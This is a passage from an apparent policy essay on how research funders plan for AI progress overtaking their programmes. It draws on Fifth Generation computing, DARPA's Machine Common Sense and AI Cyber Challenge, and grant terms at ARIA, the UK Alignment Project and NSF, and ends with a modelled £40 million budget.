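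Their warning about assumptions has held up much better. In 2011 a tester found bugs in CompCert, all in parts that the proof had assumed were correct. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs take less work. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but doesn't feel confident in a system just because someone has verified it.

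HACMS had shown attack-resistant aircraft about a decade earlier, so none of this means that AI overtook it. A new programme that mainly pays people to write proofs would be at much greater risk of being overtaken. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, reported in August that it had finished proving confidentiality for seL4 on a family of ARM processors. It had announced the basic correctness proof for those processors in April 2024. Anyone planning a similar extension should ask how much of those two years AI could now save.

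### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. It wanted to build what Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls an "epoch-making computer", which would perform like a supercomputer and serve as a basis for AI. The plan was to use logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer deduces the answers. The researchers hoped to speed this up with parallel hardware, in which many processors would make deductions at once.

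They built machines for the purpose. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project employed around 100 young engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The ministry kept its commitment and extended the last stage, so the project ran for 11 years.

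Meanwhile, ordinary workstations and personal computers were improving faster than a small series of special machines could. Under Moore's law, a machine that starts 30 times faster than ordinary ones loses that lead in a little over seven years unless its makers keep improving it. Makers of ordinary processors could also spread the cost of each improvement over millions of customers.

The project had problems beyond its special hardware. KubeDojo's *Chapter 23* records that a two-year follow-on project, which began in April 1993, moved the original project's programming language, KL1, to ordinary Unix computers. The institute behind the project also gave its software away. Faster ordinary computers should then have helped KL1, but it still didn't spread widely. By the time the institute closed in March 1995, few people wanted to build AI out of logical rules, however fast their computers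 were.

Experts who assessed the project as it ended judged it much more favourably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a uniform and efficient framework for designing machines and software together, and for the "enormous gains" from parallelism. Both judgements can be right. The engineers did much of what they set out to do, and the project advanced the theory of logic programming. But it had tied its hardware, language and theory of AI together, so little of its work was useful on its own when the field turned to other approaches. Parallel computing later became central to AI, on graphics chips running neural networks.

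### Common sense in a year

DARPA began its Machine Common Sense programme just before large language models changed the field. It aimed to give computers the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018) gave another example, in which a student puts one of two identical plants near a window and the other in a dark room, and the computer must choose which gas the plant by the window will produce more of. According to the article, training a machine on lots of earlier questions wouldn't solve such problems reliably.

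*Machine Common Sense (MCS)*, DARPA's call for proposals of 19 October 2018, described two strands of work. In one, teams would build models that matched an 18-month-old child's understanding of objects, places and the intentions of others. In the other, they would build a store of common knowledge by having software read the web, and test it on five sets of questions. Work would start in June 2019 and last four years. DARPA wanted 50% correct answers after the first year, then 60%, 70% and finally 80%.

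Only one of the five question sets was ready when the call came out. Google's language model BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues had described in a paper eight days before the call, scored 86% on that set, so the four-year target for it was out of date before applications came in.

The same thing soon happened more widely. Matt Turek, the programme's manager, told Communications of the ACM that about a year in, some teams had met most of its goals on the existing benchmarks. He credited large language models, but added, "That doesn't mean that they've learned common sense." The same article describes an older test that asks what a pronoun refers to, for example who "they" are when city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Leora Morgenstern, a researcher who had worked on the test, had expected it to require common sense, but statistics from a huge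 amount of text turned out to be enough.

This was more than moving the goalposts, because if a system can pass a test without the ability that the test is meant to measure, the fault lies at least partly with the test. Doubts persisted for years. In early 2024, *Does AI understand common sense?* (Lee, 2024) reported that some language models performed like people on such questions, but that researchers didn't think the models were ready to replace people in language tasks. Current models easily answer questions like the one about the plants, whether or not we call that ability common sense.

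DARPA's rules limited the damage. Funding did not depend on meeting the yearly targets, teams could use any technique, and after the first year they could propose new question sets. So no team had to keep building a store of knowledge by hand once a language model could do better. The strand on child development was also less likely to be overtaken, because models trained on text don't directly replace a system that learns from watching objects move. DARPA had also asked those teams to improve psychological theories of how infants think, and new AI models don't make findings about infants out of date.

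Language researchers elsewhere went through the same upheaval without a programme manager to change the rules. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 of them, who described familiar cycles of methods going in and out of fashion but also unprecedented changes, including in the field's software and its use of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history, *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*, drew on interviews with 19 current and former researchers. One of them, Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, had tried GPT-3 on the subjects of former students' doctorates and concluded that a month might now be enough to reproduce five years of work.

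Other language researchers say their work survived. Some of it surely did, but people can redefine afterwards what their work was about, much as ARIA changed which cost its thousandfold target referred to. A doctorate also trains a researcher, and Callison-Burch's former students presumably kept most of their skills even after a language model could do what they had spent years on.

### Foundations and applications

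Foundational work does not always last, which weakens the case for funders to pay for foundations and leave applications to companies. CIFAR's programme lasted, as did the proof checker, which outlasted the labour of writing proofs by hand. But the Fifth Generation project was as foundational as any project of its time, since it tried to put all of computing on a logical basis, an aim Bibel admired, and very few developers build frontier AI that way now.

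However, the most applied part of HACMS has lasted well. DARPA put verified software on a particular helicopter and let people attack it, and ARIA still cited that result when it moved Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity. One could object that HACMS worked only because of the theory beneath it, or that seL4 is a foundation because other programs run on it. But if anything that lasts counts as a foundation, the rule that foundations last can't help a funder choose in advance.

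A planner would do better to ask who else is improving the things the programme depends on, and whether those improvements will help it or compete with it. Video-game companies made CIFAR's neural networks more useful by building faster chips. Makers of ordinary computers competed directly with the Fifth Generation's special hardware. AI companies have both competed with formal verification and helped it, since their models replace people who write proofs and give everyone else more reason to ask for proofs.

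This question has limits too. Asking it would have led the Fifth Generation's managers to avoid special hardware, but the failure of KL1 on ordinary computers suggests that this would not have saved their theory of AI. And in 2004 nobody could have been confident that graphics chips would matter so much to neural networks.

### Programmes that left no story

People tell the story of CIFAR's programme because neural networks succeeded. Suppose 50 funders each backed a different unfashionable idea for ten years, and three of the ideas worked. Anyone who studied only those three would find that every funder had been patient despite general doubt. They would find the same patience in the other 47 cases, if anyone had written about them, and an overall success rate of 6%. To learn whether patience helped, they would also need to know what happened to similar ideas whose funders gave up after two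 years.

The known failures are also a biased sample. The Fifth Generation project is famous partly because it was a national effort with a grand name and a large budget. A small programme that a better tool made pointless after 18 months is unlikely to be as well documented. The interviews with language researchers probably also miss some of the people affected, because a student who left the field in 2023 is harder to find than a professor who stayed.

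Even CIFAR's record is harder to judge than it looks. In 1983 it launched an earlier programme called AI, Robotics & Society, which ended in the mid-1990s and gets far less attention. But Hinton recalls in a CIFAR article that a CIFAR fellowship was part of the reason he moved to Canada in 1987. If the earlier programme counts as a failure, CIFAR's patience with AI succeeded in one of two attempts. If it was instead the start of the later success, that success took almost 30 years, longer than almost any funder would plan for.

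The verdict on a programme also depends on when it is judged. An evaluator in 1992 had good reason to praise the Fifth Generation project, and one in 2010 might have called the neural-network programme a modest success at best. A fairer test would take every programme that one funder started in a given year, including those it closed early, and judge them all at the same later dates. DARPA's programmes would suit this test because its calls for proposals record each programme's original goals.

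## What funders write into their rules, and what flexibility costs

Funders also prepare for change through their calls for proposals and grant agreements, which specify who may alter a project, who may end it and who pays if that happens. Some public funders of AI research now offer small awards for about a year, while others still commit for four or five years.

DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018) introduced AI Exploration awards, which give researchers 18 months to establish whether a new idea is feasible. ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) paid for nine-month projects in which an AI system does the research itself, from hypothesis to final report, with experiments in a real laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project with companies, charities and other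 governments. The project's grants normally last a year, according to the institute's *How to apply*.

The other two schemes, the National AI Research Institutes and Horizon Europe's consortium grants, are larger and slower. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the institutes, which are university centres with several years of funding.

| Scheme | Award | Length | Call to start | Who may change the goals | How funding can end early |
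|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA AI Exploration | Up to $1m | Up to 18 months | 90 days (target) | DARPA sets topics and objectives, then agrees fixed milestones with the team | DARPA can decline to fund the second phase |
| ARIA AI Scientist projects | Up to £500,000 | Up to 9 months | About 11 weeks (planned) | ARIA and the team, in negotiation | Either side, with 90 days' notice |
| Alignment Project (UK government grants) | £50,000 to £1m | 6 to 24 months, usually 12 | 14 to 17 weeks (planned) | The government, by written notice | Either side, with 30 working days' notice |
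| National AI Research Institutes | About $16m to $20m | 4 to 5 years | A year or more | The institute, with NSF approval | NSF, including when its priorities change |
| Horizon Europe consortium | Usually several million euros | 3 to 4 years | Up to 8 months from deadline to signature | Consortium and funder, by formal amendment | Either side, on listed grounds |

The short schemes save time partly by leaving less to negotiate. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019) came with a model contract, and DARPA could withdraw if a winner had not signed by the 90th day. ARIA asked for only two pages. Plans still slip, however. The Institute meant to send out its first agreements on 5 November 2025, but the UK government announced the 60 winners on 20 February 2026, 29 weeks after the call opened, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition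 to safeguard AI development*. Some teams may have started before the announcement.

DARPA hardly changed AI Exploration in seven years. HigherGov's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* shows that the December 2024 announcement had the same $1 million limit and phases. That announcement closed to proposals a year later. In June 2026 DARPA and the NSF presented AI Forge, which will fund university projects of up to a year. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project.

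Long grants have become less secure in the United States. Under federal rules, an agency can end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, and in 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, many for this reason. An executive order in August 2025 then directed agencies to add termination for convenience to the terms of discretionary grants, which would let them end a grant without finding fault.

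### Flexible for whom

Under the short grants, the funder has most of the flexibility. DSIT, the UK's science ministry, uses a standard *Grant Funding Agreement* for its part of the Alignment Project. Under this agreement, the recipient "may not make any changes to the Funded Activities", but the ministry can change the scope of the work or the amount of money by giving reasonable written notice. It also reviews each grant at intervals, monthly in the template, and can then raise or cut the funding, redefine the performance measures or end the grant.

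A team that wants to change direction needs a written variation signed by both sides, and the ministry may attach new conditions. The terms are not negotiable. ARIA's *Standard Grant Agreement* is a little more balanced. A team needs written permission to change its activities, but ARIA also needs the team's agreement, which the team may not unreasonably refuse.

This is nearly the reverse of the Howard Hughes terms, under which scientists could change direction themselves and the funder promised not to abandon them quickly. The contract may be applied less strictly than it is written. Each shortlisted Alignment Project applicant worked for four weeks with an expert from the Institute, and a good adviser could approve a sensible change in an afternoon. But a team can't rely on an adviser's goodwill when making plans, particularly if the adviser might change jobs.

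### Devices for changing course

DARPA's AI Exploration has the clearest example of a short first phase. Applicants propose and price both a feasibility study of three to nine months and a proof of concept of nine to 15 months at the start. DARPA can fund both phases or only the first, in which case it later decides whether to fund the second based on the results and how much money it has left. The original proposal stays valid for 365 days, so a successful team doesn't have to compete again.

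DARPA's fixed payments for completing agreed milestones are a weakness. A team that discovers in month four that its method is obsolete has learned something useful, but it gets paid for finishing the planned work. The lemonade experiment also suggests that the threat of early termination makes people cautious. DARPA could reduce this problem by counting the first phase as complete if a team shows that its method won't work.

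A reserve is money the funder has not yet promised to anyone. Unless the funder sets a date for deciding how to use it and gives someone the authority to decide, the money will tend to go to whichever existing project has overspent. According to ARIA's *AI in Science*, ARIA had planned to spend £3 million on five or six AI Scientist projects, but after receiving 245 applications it doubled the budget to £6 million for 12 projects. It could respond to the unexpected demand within one funding round because it had access to more money.

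Grant recipients find it harder to keep reserves. The UK ministry can reclaim any money a team has not spent or committed by 31 March, the end of the government's financial year. This protects public money, but it also gives teams a reason to buy tools in February that will be cheaper or better in June.

The value of a funder's right to stop a project depends heavily on the notice period. ARIA's is 90 days, a third of a nine-month project, so it would save little by cancelling one halfway through. ARIA can cut the notice to 30 days if a team fails to deliver what it promised. The Alignment Project's notice period is 30 working days, about an eighth of a one-year grant. The ministry shortened this from the three months in its general terms, which made stopping cheaper for the government and riskier for anyone whose salary depends on the grant.

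Under Horizon Europe, the European Commission can end a project whose expected results have lost their relevance for scientific or technological reasons. Most notice clauses don't distinguish projects that have been overtaken from those that have performed badly, but this rule does. The Commission has also moved more of its grants to lump sums, which it pays for completed packages of work even if the research result is negative. Researchers still need an amendment to replace a package that no longer makes sense.

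Funders can also set milestones after choosing a team. In the cancelled Safeguarded AI competition, ARIA and the winner would have agreed them at the start of 2026, accounting for any models released since the October deadline. The AI Scientist teams could refine their deliverables during contract negotiations.

Setting milestones after selection helps the winner more than the other applicants. If ARIA rejects a team for promising less and then lets the winner lower its targets, it has rewarded optimism. A funder can limit this by keeping a record of the proposed milestones and why it changed them.

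### The AI Cyber Challenge

Finally, funders can specify the problem and leave the method open, as DARPA did in its AI Cyber Challenge from August 2023 to August 2025. Entrants had to build systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided access to their technology for the contest, but DARPA did not prescribe a model or technique.

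The organisers planted flaws in real programs for the scored rounds, so they knew what there was to find. A system had to prove that a flaw was real, for example with an input that crashed the program. It earned more points for a repair that removed the flaw and kept the program working. The rules applied equally to systems built around any model and to those that relied mostly on older methods such as fuzzing.

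About 40 teams entered the semi-final in August 2024, and DARPA gave $2 million to each of the top seven to continue. In the final a year later, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

| | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Previously unknown real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

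The figures come from DARPA and combine all the teams' results. The two rounds used different programs and budgets, so the improvement is not an exact measure of progress. In the final, each task cost about $152 on average.

Between rounds, teams could replace their language models and keep the rest of their software. Some used Claude Sonnet 4 in the final, a model Anthropic released nine months after the semi-final. DARPA also held unscored practice rounds where teams could test such changes. The newer models don't fully explain the final's results, because teams had also rewritten much of their own code. Trail of Bits came second without using the more expensive reasoning models, which suggests that good conventional engineering still mattered a lot.

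By late 2026 the results looked less exceptional. Claude's bug-finding in the 123-library project showed that a general-purpose model could do much of what the finalists had built specialised systems to do. The comparison is loose because nobody had planted the bugs in those libraries, and the two efforts had different rules and budgets.

The contest still came first, and it had effects beyond the competing teams. The one real flaw found in the semi-final was in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google researchers said this inspired them to point their own AI agent at SQLite, and it found another flaw within months. DARPA also required the finalists to publish their systems as open source. The contest may have brought automated repair forward by a year or so, though Google's quick success suggests that the companies would not have been far behind.

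A contest suits this problem because a computer can check most of the answers. A contest for a new theory of how language models work would be harder to run. Contests also shift risk to the entrants. Only seven small companies received $1 million each in advance, and a team that came eighth in the semi-final got no prize for a year's work.

### What flexibility costs

Flexible funding means more competitions, and most applicants lose. ARIA funded 12 of 245 AI Scientist proposals, or 5%. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. For an earlier scheme, the institute used more than 150 external reviewers to help choose 20 grants of up to £200,000.

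Short application forms remove much of this cost. If a two-page proposal takes three days and a researcher's day costs £400, the 245 proposals to ARIA cost about £290,000, or 5% of the £6 million awarded. If each applicant had spent 30 days on a proposal like those for Safeguarded AI, the cost would have been £2.9 million, nearly half of the £6 million. The Alignment Project asked for a short expression of interest first and invited only 101 teams to write a full application, which is a good compromise for larger grants.

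Job insecurity is a more serious problem, because short forms don't make jobs more secure. The UK ministry will not pay the cost of ending anyone's employment when an Alignment Project grant stops. It also normally reimburses teams monthly, after they have spent the money, so a small organisation without savings may struggle even if nothing goes wrong. People with good offers elsewhere can avoid these terms, and many people in AI have such offers.

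A funder can restore some job security by guaranteeing staff six months' pay if it cancels the programme. For a programme that employs 60 people at £80,000 each, this would cost at most £2.4 million, or 6% of a £40 million budget, and the funder would pay only if it cancelled. Staff could use the time to finish a paper or find another job, and managers might find it easier to admit that the work was no longer worth doing.

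Frequent revision can also lead funders to overreact to news. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges, which DARPA promises to revisit every six months. Projects can last a year, so a team could deliver its results after its challenge has been dropped from the list. Universities may also take too long to sign contracts for this schedule. DARPA asked them whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection, and asked those that hadn't to explain why.

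The danger is smaller if the listed problems are lasting ones. AI Forge covers how to understand AI systems, control them and protect them from attack, and all three problems are likely to remain next spring. Eight leading AI companies helped to draw up the challenges. They know better than DARPA what they will do without public money, but they could also steer universities towards work that mainly helps the companies. A sensible rule would be to review the methods every six months and the problems every two years, or sooner if several separate developments suggest the same change.

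Flexible rules also make it harder to hold a funder to account. Alignment Project teams must report on their milestones and open their accounts to auditors for up to seven years after the grant ends, while the ministry can change the same project with a letter. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open in the summer, but by August it said in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". There may have been a good reason, but the change hurt anyone who had saved an idea or kept a colleague free for the summer.

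Public bodies could fix this at almost no cost, and without giving up their discretion, by keeping a public record of changed goals, as Anthropic does for its safety roadmap, and adding the name of the person responsible for each change.

Finally, managers can describe almost any failure as a pivot. If a project is going badly when a new model comes out, the manager can blame the model. The best protection is to define at the start what would count as being overtaken, and to have somebody outside the programme check whether the project meets that definition when the manager proposes a pivot.

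ARIA's AI Scientist projects include a version of this protection. ARIA (2025) wasn't sure anyone knew "where the frontier actually is", so it asked each team for two problems, one that its system should solve and a harder one on which it might fail. ARIA can learn where the limits are from a failure on the harder problem, but a failure on the easier one means that the team misjudged its own system, which later developments can't excuse. Because the teams proposed both problems, ARIA had to watch for teams making the first one too easy.

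### A £40 million budget, committed or phased

Suppose a funder has £40 million for a four-year programme and can spend £10 million a year. Each year's work produces results worth £15 million as long as outside progress has not overtaken it. Once that happens, any further work on the original goal is worth nothing, but earlier results keep their value. The funder has three choices:

- It commits the whole sum to a fixed goal, and the team carries on to the end whatever happens.
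- It releases the money a year at a time, stops as soon as outside progress overtakes the work, and keeps the rest. Staff turnover and reviews reduce the value of the work by 10%.
- It commits the whole sum but lets the team change its goal. New work is worth £12 million a year, less than the original because it is the team's second choice, and outside progress does not overtake it again.

The table gives the expected value of the results minus the money spent.

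| Chance each year that outside progress overtakes the goal | Committed, fixed goal | Released yearly | Committed, adaptive goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £15.6m | £13.0m | £19.1m |
| 10% | £11.6m | £12.0m | £18.3m |
| 25% | £1.0m | £9.6m | £16.2m |

If the goal is fixed, the funder should commit all the money at the start when the yearly risk is below about 9%, and release it in phases when the risk is higher. Below that threshold, the work lost to phasing outweighs the savings. A programme on infant psychology might well fall below it, but a programme to build an AI coding tool almost certainly wouldn't.

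These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If they wrongly stop one healthy programme in ten at each review, the phased plan earns £10.5 million at a 10% risk and falls behind the fixed commitment. At a 25% risk it stays well ahead, because continuing without reviews is expensive.

The results also look worse if all the value comes at the end, as it might with a new chip or a clinical trial. Suppose the programme produces a single result worth £60 million, but only if nothing overtakes it before the last year. At a 25% risk, the funder loses £14.7 million on average if it commits all the money upfront and £4.6 million if it releases the money yearly, so it should not fund the programme either way. It might do better to ask whether the team could produce something useful by the end of the second year.

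The adaptive commitment does best in every row of the table, but only if pivots are quick. At a 25% risk, a pivot that wastes six months reduces the commitment's advantage over spending nothing from £16.2 million to £12.7 million. If the pivot wastes a year, the advantage falls to £9.3 million, slightly worse than yearly release. A delay that long is realistic, since ARIA took up to a year to replace the work it dropped from Safeguarded AI.

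It also depends on the team being willing to change. A team that keeps working on its old goal regardless of the news turns the adaptive plan back into the fixed one, worth £1.0 million at a 25% risk. If willing teams pivot without delay, the adaptive plan beats yearly release only if the team changes course at least 56% of the time when it should. A funder that has worked with the team before may be able to judge this. With an unfamiliar team, it could release only the first year's money, see how the team handles its first unwelcome result, and then commit the other £30 million.
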